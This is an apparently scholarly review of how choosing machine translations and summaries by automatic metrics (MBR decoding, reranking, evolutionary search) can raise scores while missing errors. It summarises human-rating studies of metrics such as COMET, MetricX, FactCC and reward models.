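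The loss of accuracy is better supported than the gain in fluency. Kovacs and colleagues split the English–German and Chinese–English ratings into seven domains, such as news and user reviews. Compared with greedy decoding, MBR decoding with MetricX had a higher accuracy penalty in six of the seven domains, but a lower fluency penalty in only three. The samples for each domain are small, so these counts are better evidence than the result in any one domain.

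The 2021 error counts only partly fit their explanation, because MBR decoding with BLEURT improved accuracy as well as style. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German ratings, the largest reduction was in terms that didn't suit the context, where major errors fell from 151 to 98. Major errors of awkward style fell from 66 to 46, mistranslations from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7.

Kovacs and colleagues also suggest that MetricX misses inaccuracies because it compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references and not with the source, so it doesn't penalise the translation model's common mistakes. This may well happen, but it can't be the whole explanation. CometKiwi23-XXL uses the source and no references, and the translations selected with it had a higher total penalty than greedy decoding in all seven domains, although only one of those differences was significant.

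Fluency is also a doubtful explanation for the declines in lower-resource languages. Three of the four significant declines were in Swahili and Malayalam, which have far fewer human ratings for training a metric than German does. A weak metric seems at least as likely to have caused those declines as a strong translator.

The gains might also shrink for a simpler reason, which is that samples from a better model probably differ less in quality. If the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed, this reduces the benefit of selection over a random sample but never makes it negative. But greedy decoding is usually better than a random sample, so selection has to make up that difference before it shows a gain over greedy decoding, and a weak metric might not be enough. When the chosen text contains an error that most of the pool doesn't, as in the example about the seller, the metric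 has done harm.

The results are also hard to compare directly with earlier work. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT as the utility metric in both of their successes, but the human evaluation of Gemini did not include it. Kovacs and colleagues doubt that BLEURT would have done better, because its correlations with the MQM penalties were about as weak as the other metrics'. Their study also used only one generator and one rater per translation. The results are noisy enough that "no general improvement" is compatible with a small gain or a small loss.

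### Larger pools and smaller models

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) treated sampling more candidate translations as an alternative to using a larger model. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model runs rather than during training. They took five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, drew up to 1,024 samples per segment and reranked them with CometKiwi-22, a metric that needs no reference translation.

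Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model under ESA, where 100 is the best score.

| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7 billion | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14 billion | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32 billion | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72 billion | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The human reference scored 73.49. Reranking made the 7-billion-parameter model about as good as a single sample from the 32-billion one, and the 14-billion model about as good as a single sample from the 72-billion one. BLEU scores would not have shown this, because the small models never overtook the larger ones on that metric.

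Different baselines may explain why these results appear to contradict those of Kovacs and colleagues. Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with one sample at a temperature of 1, not with greedy decoding. Such a sample can include unlikely tokens, so a metric can improve on it a lot just by rejecting bad samples. Some of the gain, perhaps much of it for the small models, therefore comes from avoiding bad random samples. For the larger models, the gain is about 5 points on 50 segments, and it's unclear how much would remain against greedy decoding.

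The sample is also small enough for odd results, such as the 7-billion-parameter model scoring below the 3-billion-parameter one before reranking. The annotators rated only translations chosen from pools of 1 and 1,024, so their ratings can't show whether quality peaked between those sizes.

For English–Icelandic, the lexical scores fell as the pool grew for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics kept rising. In one example, a single sample was nonsensical pseudo-Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.298. The best of 1,024 samples scored 0.804 and was almost entirely in Chinese. The Chinese conveys much of the source's meaning, which may explain the high score, but it is useless to an Icelandic reader. Nobody rated the Icelandic outputs, but the failure in this example is clear without ratings.

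### Human judgements from 2026

In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had people compare translations chosen from pools of 30, which Qwen3-32B generated by either parallel or sequential sampling. Parallel sampling draws each translation independently. In sequential sampling, the model is given its earlier attempts and prompted to translate again to produce a better version. CometKiwi-XL, another reference-free metric, chose one translation from each pool.

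Volunteer native speakers compared translations without knowing which method had produced them, on 100 segments per experiment. On average across five target languages, they preferred the translation the metric chose from the sequential pool to the model's first attempt for accuracy, fluency and style. They also preferred the second attempt to the first when no metric was used to choose it, so some of the improvement came from asking the model to revise.

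The volunteers compared the two chosen translations and found the sequential one more fluent and better in style, but the parallel one more accurate. Kovacs and colleagues describe a similar exchange of accuracy for fluency, though here the same metric chose both translations, so the difference came from the candidates. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model gradually strays from the source as it rewrites its own text. MetricX-24 didn't register the lower accuracy. Averaged over six languages, it gave the sequential choices 2.69 error points and the parallel ones 3.01.

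Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They used translations that people had already scored under ESA at WMT 2025, covering about 200 source paragraphs for each of two language pairs. For each paragraph, they took eight translations at random from up to 18 systems and tested which metric could find the best one.

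| Chooser | Kendall correlation, English–Chinese | Found the best, English–Chinese | Kendall correlation, English–Russian | Found the best, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 (largest version) | 0.023 | 18.2% | 0.064 | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning | 0.231 | 17.7% | 0.308 | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.226 | 22.2% | 0.297 | 35.5% |

A random choice would find the best of eight translations about 12.5% of the time. CometKiwi-23-XXL had the highest correlations of any learned metric, but they were only 0.052 for English–Chinese and 0.086 for English–Russian. Wu and colleagues conclude that such metrics "completely fail" at this task. The two language models, which compared translations in pairs, did much better for English–Russian. Their correlations were also higher for English–Chinese, but they found the best translation hardly more often than MetricX-24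 did.

The test may be harder for the metrics than ordinary reranking. The eight translations came from different systems, and some of those systems had probably used learned metrics in training or selection, which would make their outputs harder for a metric to tell apart. The texts were also whole paragraphs, while COMET metrics can process only 512 tokens. Still, a developer would now want a metric to choose among good translations by strong systems, as this test requires.

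### When does reranking still help?

Selection helps most when a model's usual output is poor but its pool of candidates contains something better. In Tan and colleagues' ratings, the gains were far larger for the two smallest models than for the two largest. *Quality-Aware Decoding* also found its most consistent gains with small models, and random sampling can't explain those gains because the baseline was beam search.

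Freitag and colleagues' small model seems to be an exception, since MBR decoding made its translations worse. The likely reason is that they sampled from the full vocabulary, so a weak model would have produced many bad candidates and many bad pseudo-references. *Quality-Aware Decoding* took its small models' candidates from beam search, and when it tried unrestricted sampling, the automatic scores mostly fell well below the baseline. A weak model can therefore benefit from selection, but probably not when its candidates come from unrestricted sampling.

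Reranking can be practical even when a larger model would translate better. According to the learned metrics, the best of eight samples from Qwen2.5's 14-billion-parameter model is about as good as one sample from the 72-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues put the memory needed at about 28 gigabytes for the smaller model and 114 for the larger. They also found that larger models were usually better for a fixed amount of computation, so reranking a smaller model makes most sense for someone who is short of memory and can wait.

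Searching more candidates doesn't always improve translations. When Chen and colleagues reranked with CometKiwi-22 but stopped the search before using the full pool of 512 candidates, the CometKiwi score was lower, as it must be on average. But for Hy-MT2, a recent translation model, stopping early raised chrF++ from 47.67 to 48.77 on WMT 2024 and improved the GEMBA-MQM score from −2.37 to −2.03. With MBR decoding, stopping early barely changed either score. This fits the human evidence that reference-free reranking is riskier than MBR decoding, though Chen and colleagues had no human ratings of their own.

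The useful pool size also depends on the sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, drew 1,024 candidates for each sentence and measured how quality grew with the pool. For TowerPlus-2B, a small translation model, about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving. Sentences tended to gain more when the model's next-token predictions were more uncertain during greedy decoding. The rank correlation between this uncertainty and the gain was 0.69 with MBR decoding and 0.43 with reranking.

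A developer could use that signal to search for a better translation only where the first one is uncertain. But in these main results, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured the gains with COMET-22, which was also the utility metric for MBR decoding. The correlation may be higher partly because uncertain sentences offer more room to raise COMET-22, whether or not a reader would notice the difference.

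## Which errors does a metric fail to penalise?

Selecting translations by their metric scores can also reveal errors that the metric fails to penalise. An error that appears in one output in fifty barely affects a validation figure, but it becomes easy to notice if many of the selected translations contain it.

How common an error becomes in the selected text depends on whether the metric ignores it or rewards it. Suppose 2% of candidates contain a certain error. If the metric ignores the error, and the error is unrelated to anything else the metric measures, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will contain it 2% of the time, the same rate as a random candidate. If the error guarantees a top score, the highest-scoring candidate will contain it 87% of the time.

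### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for flaws in COMET by using it to select translations. They trained translation models between English and German, drew 100 unrestricted samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction, and chose among them by MBR decoding. In one German sentence, a musician called Green leaves a band in 1970. Decoding with COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." Decoding with the lexical metric chrF++ selected a clumsier translation with the right year. For another sentence, the translation selected with COMET misspelled the Algerian president's name, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

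To measure how often numbers were mistranslated, they compared the numbers in each source with those in the chosen translation and checked the mismatches by hand. About 4.4% of numbers were actually wrong when translations were chosen with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET, which was trained on direct assessments, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

Beam search got more numbers right than any of these methods, so some of the errors come from sampling. Sampling doesn't explain the differences between the metrics, because all of them were applied to the same samples. Pseudo-references explain part of the 2021 version's poor result. When Amrhein and Sennrich used two human references instead, it was as accurate as BLEU on numbers in German–English translation but still clearly less accurate than chrF++ in English–German.

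They then measured the weakness directly. They took a human translation $h$, changed one thing to get $h'$, and calculated how much its average COMET score against the same 100 samples changed:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left[u(x, h', r_j) - u(x, h, r_j)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the source and $r_j$ is a sample used as a pseudo-reference. The table gives the average change for the 2020 COMET and for a version they retrained to detect such errors.

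| Change to the human translation | German–English, original | German–English, retrained | English–German, original | English–German, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit substituted | −0.024 | −0.305 | −0.011 | −0.264 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.547 | −0.040 | −0.470 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.267 | −0.103 | −0.271 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.320 | −0.347 | −0.370 |
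| Source copied untranslated | −0.593 | −0.306 | −1.449 | −0.852 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.225 | −1.560 | −1.498 |

The original COMET deducted five to nine times as much for a wrong noun as for a wrong number. The comparison is a little unfair, because a random noun often makes a sentence absurd, while a wrong year still reads normally. But the penalty for a wrong number is also small compared with the effect of replacing one human translation with another equally valid one, which moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore outscore a correct one if COMET scores the rest of its wording slightly higher.

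COMET penalises wrong numbers, but too lightly to decide the outcome when candidates differ in several ways at once. This explains the reassuring result of an earlier test at WMT 2021, where COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers.

### Can retraining remove the weakness?

To retrain the metric, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples to the original 640,000. They made these examples by damaging numbers and names in real translations and lowering the translations' human scores. The table shows results for the largest deduction they tried, 0.8 standard deviations.

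After Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with synthetic data, its penalty for damaging a number, averaged over all the changes they tested, rose about tenfold and overtook the penalty for damaging a noun. Substituting a single digit still drew a smaller penalty than substituting a letter in a noun. Translations chosen with the retrained metric had more correct numbers and names than before, but in every comparison at least one lexical metric did better. Raising the share of synthetic data above 10% reduced the benefit. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers very similarly, which later training can't easily undo.

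Retraining changed the average system-level correlation with human ratings, the usual validation measure, by only 0.006, although the metric now treated numbers very differently. A developer who looked only at that correlation would have had no reason to prefer either version.

As a side effect, the retrained German–English metric deducted less for leaving the whole sentence in German than for getting one number wrong. By contrast, under the MQM rules for human scoring that WMT (2025) published for its evaluation task, an untranslated segment gets −25 and a major error loses 5 points. Training a metric to detect one error can evidently make it penalise another less, so a developer should retest the errors that the old version handled well.

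### A mistake that reads well

A plausible mistake about what happened is harder to search for than a wrong number. In the online-shopping example from Kovacs and colleagues, the seller replies in Chinese with only "not yet", and the buyer's question in the previous sentence makes clear that this means "not yet shipped". The translation selected using MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, "don't have it in stock yet", is plausible from the reply alone but wrong in context.

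Kovacs and colleagues also report how five metrics scored this translation and the greedy one, "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon."

| Metric | Greedy translation | "In stock" translation | Scored higher in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.659 | 0.259 | "in stock" |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.999 | 1.000 | "in stock" |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 0.88 | 0.94 | greedy |
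| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.83 | 0.70 | greedy |
| COMET22 | 0.74 | 0.68 | greedy |

MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scored these translations against a human reference, so bad pseudo-references can't fully explain the mistake. XCOMET-XXL gave every translation of the sentence between 0.997 and 1.000, barely distinguishing them. A difference of about 0.001 then led to the selection of a translation with an error penalised 10 MQM points.

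The other three metrics scored the wrong version lower, so the error was detectable even without the previous sentence. The human ratings in this example are also noisy. The same rater found no error in a translation saying that the item was "not ready yet", but deducted 5 points for accuracy from one saying that it was "not yet ready".

### Searching outside the pool

Reranking and MBR decoding can reveal a flaw only if a candidate contains it. *Breeding Machine Translations* removes that limit with an evolutionary search that edits the candidates:

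1. Start with 40 translations of a Czech sentence into English, 20 from beam search and 20 from sampling, each copied 50 times.
2. Score all 2,000 and choose parents by repeatedly taking the best of three.
3. Cut some pairs of parents at a random point and swap the ends.
4. Replace, delete or insert a few random words, then return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

The new words can come from the candidates, a bilingual dictionary or a list of English words. The experiments covered 150 sentences and used UniTE, a learned metric from a different team, as one of the checks on the result. Higher is better for all the scores below.

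| How the translation was chosen | COMET-QE, when optimised | UniTE | COMET, when optimised | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable candidate | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Best of the 40 candidates | 0.384 | 0.327 | 0.585 | 0.341 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.555 | 0.032 | 0.619 | 0.336 |

Choosing among 40 candidates with COMET-QE slightly improved the UniTE score. The evolutionary search raised the COMET-QE score much further, but the UniTE score collapsed, and 99% of the final texts were not in the original pool. When the search instead used COMET, which compared each text with the original candidates as pseudo-references, about half of the final texts were new and the UniTE score hardly changed.

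The search also showed which features COMET-QE overrated. The search turned one correct initial translation, "Model was killed by chef", into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". COMET-QE gave high scores to added names, added adjectives and very unusual words, and low scores to punctuation. Because the metric rewards these errors, more search produces more of them.

In a separate search for such failures, the method used human references when the metric accepted them and drew new words from the English word list. When the method optimised COMET-QE, that metric's score rose while UniTE's fell for 142 of the 150 sentences. When it optimised COMET, this happened for 57. These counts probably overstate how many translations became noticeably worse, because a change of 0.001 in each score was enough to count. No people rated the results, though a phrase like "molluscan stalkier"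 is clearly wrong without a rating. UniTE may also share some of COMET's flaws.

An ordinary translation model would almost never generate that sentence, so reranking is unlikely to select it. The flaw matters more for methods that can produce text unlike the model's usual output, such as training on a metric. Training on BLEURT has produced "universal translations" that score well regardless of the source text.

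### Copied, empty and wrong-language text

In Amrhein and Sennrich's test, COMET deducted more points for an untranslated copy of the source than for any of the altered numbers, names or nouns, although the deduction was much larger for English–German than for German–English. COMET had text in the target language to compare the copy against. A reference-free metric that isn't told the target language has less evidence that a copy is wrong, since the copy has exactly the source's meaning.

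In one test, the 2022 COMET deducted little for translations into a closely related wrong language. Zouhar and colleagues gave the metric one system's Ukrainian translations in place of its Russian ones, with Russian references, and the average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Even Chinese translations scored 0.536, above the 0.463 for fluent but unrelated Russian sentences. The researchers recommend identifying the language separately and setting the score to zero if it is wrong.

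They give the same advice for empty output. COMET gives empty strings low scores on average, but it sometimes scores an empty string higher than a real translation of the same sentence. This happened for 8 of 550 German–English sentences with the reference-free version and 1 of 550 with the reference-based version.

Zouhar and colleagues also showed that a metric can learn to reward an irrelevant feature. They trained a version of COMET on translations with the year added at the start of each. Later systems had tended to get better ratings. At test time, changing the label from 2019 to 2021 raised the average score of identical translations from 0.737 to 0.749. They introduced this flaw deliberately, but other features that accompany high ratings, such as subject matter, could have the same effect.

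Other pitfalls come from the software. Someone reranking many candidates might compress COMET to save time. Storing its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 barely changed its accuracy. With 8 bits, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs that COMET ordered correctly fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, which is worse than chance.

### What have newer metrics fixed?

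Newer versions of COMET seem to resist random edits better, though all the evidence for this comes from other automatic metrics. In *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) repeated the evolutionary search on the same 150 sentences, optimising COMET and its reference-free counterpart together. With the 2020 versions, BLEU fell from 30.1 to 25.1 and BLEURT was almost unchanged. With the 2022 versions, BLEU rose to 31.7 and BLEURT rose from 0.707 to 0.731. Jon et al. suggest that the newer metrics handle invented content and unexpected words better. The search also produced fewer new texts with the 2022 versions (57% against 86%), which would be expected if random edits raised the score less easily.

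Some metrics still scored empty and wrong-language outputs too highly in 2025. In *MSLC25*, Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested metrics entered at WMT on Japanese–Chinese translation. MetricX-25 gave empty outputs scores around the middle of its range, even though its training data included synthetic bad translations. The researchers also compared translations entirely in English with ones that mixed English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English version higher in 16 of 18 cases, and the reference-free CometKiwi did so in 17. It is strange to rate mixed text below text with no Chinese, even if the right score for mixed text is debatable.

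The metric mr7.2.1, which prompts a general language model, scored the mixed version higher every time. It also gave its lowest score whenever a system produced text from an empty source, and very low scores to most empty translations. Prompting a language model therefore helped with these cases, but some empty translations of longer passages still scored in the top half of the metric's range.

Some new metrics also have trouble penalising nonsense. Knowles and colleagues saved translations from early in a model's training, when its output was repetitive and almost unreadable. The University of Amsterdam's metric, which scores a translation by how probable its words are, rated the worst of these about as highly as translations from the strong WMT systems. This may be because repetition is easy to predict. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some difficulty ranking the worst outputs.

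Fixing known flaws one at a time has not made the scores reliable overall. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, while human raters placed it considerably lower. This gap shows that the metrics overrated the system, but someone still has to read the translations to find out which errors the metrics missed.

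## What happens when summaries are chosen to raise a score?

Unlike a translator, a summariser can copy sentences from the article it is given. A copied sentence is normally as fluent and accurate as the article. *FEQA* (2020) describes extractive summarisers as largely faithful for this reason, where faithful means adding nothing the source doesn't support, and reports that errors become more frequent as models reword more. A faithfulness metric should therefore give copied sentences high scores. But an unimportant sentence copied from the article is as faithful as an important one, so copying can raise the score without making the summary more useful.

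Copying smaller pieces is riskier. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an article saying that Prince George may soon have a sibling because the duchess is about to have her second child. The generated summary attaches the prince's name to the words about the duchess's due date, so it says George is about to give birth. Every word is copied from a single source sentence, in runs of 2 and 11 words.

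### How summary metrics compute a score

One family of metrics uses entailment models, which estimate the probability $N(d, s)$ that a sentence $s$ follows from a sentence $d$. Falke and colleagues score a summary of $n$ sentences against a document $D$ as

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

The formula takes the maximum because one supporting source sentence is enough, and the average because every summary sentence needs support. A copied sentence follows from itself, so an ideal entailment model would give any extract a score of about 1, whichever sentences it contained. The formula doesn't measure how much of the article the summary covers. It can also penalise good writing, because a sentence that correctly combines two source sentences may not follow from either alone.

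Two later metrics are trained specifically on summaries. FactCC is a BERT model that predicts whether an article supports a summary. Its developers made the training examples by altering sentences from articles. DAE checks the grammatical links between words, such as that between a verb and its subject. In the royal example, it should detect that George is never the one giving birth in the article.

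Question-answering metrics typically generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. Copying from the source helps the score because the same words appear in both texts. QuestEval also generates questions from the source, so a longer summary can score higher by containing more of the answers. Deutsch and colleagues explain that QuestEval can weight each source question by the estimated chance that a human-written news summary would contain the answer. That should favour important content, at least in news.

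A metric can also penalise length directly. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) uses the factor

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(20\,\frac{|s|}{|d|} - 10\right)}$$

where $|s|$ and $|d|$ are the lengths of the summary and the document. The factor is close to zero for a copy of the whole document and 0.5 for a summary half as long. For a summary a fifth as long it is 0.998, so a system could still add sentences up to that point almost for free.

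### How closely do the scores follow copying?

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared FactCC and DAE with two simple measures of copying. Coverage is the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the article, and density is the average length of the runs of copied words. They call such measures spurious correlates because the measures correlate with faithfulness in the test data but can't be used to distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

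On summaries from 16 systems, FactCC correlated at 0.36 with human faithfulness ratings and at 0.59 with density. DAE correlated at 0.38 and 0.76. This comparison makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they are, because human ratings are noisy and density is an exact count. But density alone matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC.

Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each measure correctly picked the more faithful of two systems. They repeated the test within a group of the best systems of the time, those that were both faithful and abstractive, meaning they mostly reworded the article.

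| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Density varies little within the second group, so it can't rank those systems. The accuracy of FactCC and DAE fell along with density's, to below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests more strongly than the correlations did that both metrics had depended on copying. The exact percentages are uncertain because the group is small and its systems are close in quality.

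The last row shows that the dependence is partly avoidable. Durmus and colleagues trained a metric alongside a second network that tried to predict density from the metric's internal representation, and they adjusted the representation to make that prediction fail. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28. Without this step, the same model ranked only 27.7% of the pairs in the difficult group correctly.

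They found similar shortcuts in metrics for chatbot replies. On one dataset, a score combining a reply's length and its predictability to GPT-2 matched human ratings better than any of the learned metrics, although neither feature takes the conversation into account.

### Do gains in faithfulness come from more copying?

If metrics give copied text higher scores, a method that improves faithfulness might just be copying more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested this by measuring how much copying alone improves faithfulness. They sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a summariser on each group. Three people then judged whether each output was faithful, for 200 articles per model.

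On Gigaword, a dataset in which the model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, the most abstractive of the four models had a coverage of 50.3% and a faithfulness rating of 71.8%, while the most extractive had 86.9% and 89.2%. The four models form a control curve, and a method improves on copying only if it lies above that curve. The last column below estimates the curve by drawing straight lines between the four models.

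| System | Coverage | Faithfulness rating | Rating expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training guided by DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector, balanced threshold | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Selector, strict threshold | 79.9% | 88.0% | 87.9% |

Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly. Both this method and training guided by DAE beat the baseline by three to four points, but neither beat the control curve. On a second dataset, of one-sentence summaries of how-to instructions, training guided by DAE did beat the curve, so its gains don't always come from copying.

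The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one candidate from each of the four control models, scores them with a version of FactCC retrained on the human judgements, and keeps the most abstractive candidate whose score passes a threshold, rather than the one with the highest score. With the balanced threshold, its faithfulness was less than one point above the baseline's, too small a difference to mean much with 200 headlines. The main improvement was much less copying with no loss of faithfulness. Selecting by human judgements instead of the metric raised faithfulness to 98.0% at almost the same coverage, so the metric was missing many good candidates.

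### What if a system chooses from thousands of summaries?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used either ROUGE or a reward model to choose summaries from pools of up to 2,048, then had people judge the chosen ones. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote the candidates. The source texts were Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. Raters compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained the reward models to predict which one a rater would prefer.

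When summaries were selected by ROUGE, the share of winners that people preferred to the human-written summaries peaked early as the pool grew, then declined. The winners' average ROUGE score can only rise as the pool grows, so this is over-optimisation as defined earlier. When a reward model was used instead, preference peaked later and substantially higher. ROUGE did worse even though it was computed by comparing each candidate with the human summary, an advantage the reward model lacked. The models are now old, and the position of each peak is a poor guide to current systems, but the learned metric clearly selected better text than the lexical one in this experiment.

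How often each metric agreed with human raters helps explain the result. For two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one a rater preferred 57.7% of the time. Simply choosing the summary that copied more of the post matched the rater's preference 58.0% of the time. The larger reward model reached 70.8%, slightly above the 68.6% agreement between two raters. On summaries by a model trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward models' agreement was still 62%.

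The reward models had their own biases. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher 66% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%. The smaller model was also biased towards requests for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories, whose posters weren't asking for advice, raised the score about two thirds of the time. The model may have acquired this bias because many other Reddit posts do ask for advice.

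### Does reranking make summaries more accurate?

The first attempt to rerank summaries by entailment had mixed results. Falke and colleagues tested five entailment models on 107 news articles, each with five candidate summaries that included at least one correct and one incorrect. Before reranking, the top summary was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with a model based on BERT lowered this to 28.0%. Two of the other models lowered it slightly, and two raised it.

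Falke and colleagues then tried ESIM, one of the slightly helpful models, on 100 new articles with 100 candidates each. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This could easily be chance, since 11 summaries improved and 14 got worse, so it is weak evidence that a larger pool does more harm. They didn't yet have the BERT model when they paid for these ratings, so the most promising method never got the same test.

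One example shows how word overlap can mislead an entailment model. An article says that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. One generated sentence reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this a probability of at least 96% of following from the article, and only BERT gave a correct alternative a higher score.

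Later rerankers did better. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that reranking by one faithfulness metric often overfits to it and lowers the scores from others. They combined FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the article, set the weights to match human judgements, and used the combined score to choose among ten beam-search candidates. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries in which invented details are common, human raters found major factual errors in 36.5% of the generated summaries, down from 44.5%. Part of this gain may come from more copying, which all four metrics tend to favour, but readers still benefit from fewer major errors.

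*SummaReranker* (2022) also reports a gain. Three graduate students compared its choices with the top beam-search summaries, using 50 pairs from each of three datasets, and on average they more often picked the reranked summary as the more faithful. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses a narrower reranker, which checks only for dates, amounts and other quantities that the source doesn't support. COMET penalised this kind of error too lightly in translation.

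The most recent human ratings show little change. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) combined MBR decoding with a reference-free metric, either FENICE or FIZZ, which splits a summary into separate facts and checks each against the article. The MBR part used an entailment-based utility metric and counted for 75% of the final score. Crowdworkers rated summaries of 50 news articles from 1 to 5.

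| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser's ordinary output | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.56 |
| MBR decoding alone | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.57 |
| MBR decoding with FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.63 |
| MBR decoding with FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.48 |
| Human reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.92 |

An overall gain of 0.07 points on 50 articles is weak support for Soetedjo and colleagues' conclusion that people consistently preferred their method, although the same crowdworkers' rankings do favour MBR decoding, both alone and with FENICE. The ordinary summaries were already close to the top of the factuality scale, so there was little room for improvement.

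Their measure of agreement between raters is also inflated, for the same reason as a top metric score. They calculated the correlation between each pair of the three raters, kept the highest for each article and averaged those to get 0.703, which is higher than the average over all pairs would be.

Automatic scores changed much more than human ratings, and in both directions. With candidates from epsilon sampling, MBR decoding with FENICE raised the average FIZZ score from 39.4 to 52.4, but nobody rated those summaries. With beam-search candidates, which people did rate, MBR decoding alone lowered the FIZZ score from 68.4 to 60.6, averaged over three summarisers, while the human factuality rating for one of the three fell by only 0.05. Soetedjo and colleagues note that the bias MBR decoding introduces has been studied extensively in translation but remains largely unexplored in summarisation.

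### Are extracts that score highly any good?

A summary made of copied sentences can be good. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score news summaries from 1 to 7, and the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, while the human reference scored 5.54. The extracts were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length. In many of the cases where the reference did much worse, it had left out a key point or included information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

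News articles usually put the main points first, but Reddit posts have no such convention, and simple extracts did poorly on them. A metric that rewards copying may therefore do little harm on news and much more elsewhere. Most experiments on summary metrics use news.

This also makes it harder to interpret the low ROUGE-2 scores of the summaries that Deutsch and colleagues built by greedy extraction to raise the QuestEval score. Those ROUGE-2 scores measure overlap with the same kind of reference summary that raters in Stiennon and colleagues' study liked less than the article's opening. Nobody appears to have published human ratings of summaries built by greedy extraction to raise a learned metric's score.

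The closest human evidence comes from *COLO* (2022), which trained extractive summarisers to rank candidate summaries by a metric. Two doctoral students ranked five summaries of each of 30 news articles from 1 (best) to 5. The average rank was 2.90 for the version based on BERTScore, 3.35 for the version based on ROUGE, 4.33 for the ordinary extractive model and 1.32 for the human reference. Optimising a metric therefore seems to have improved these extracts, though the sample is tiny and the method learned from the metric instead of using it to search for a summary of each new article. The reference's high rank also conflicts with the ratings from Stiennon and colleagues and from Soetedjo and colleagues, so how well news references do depends heavily on who rates them and what the raters look for.

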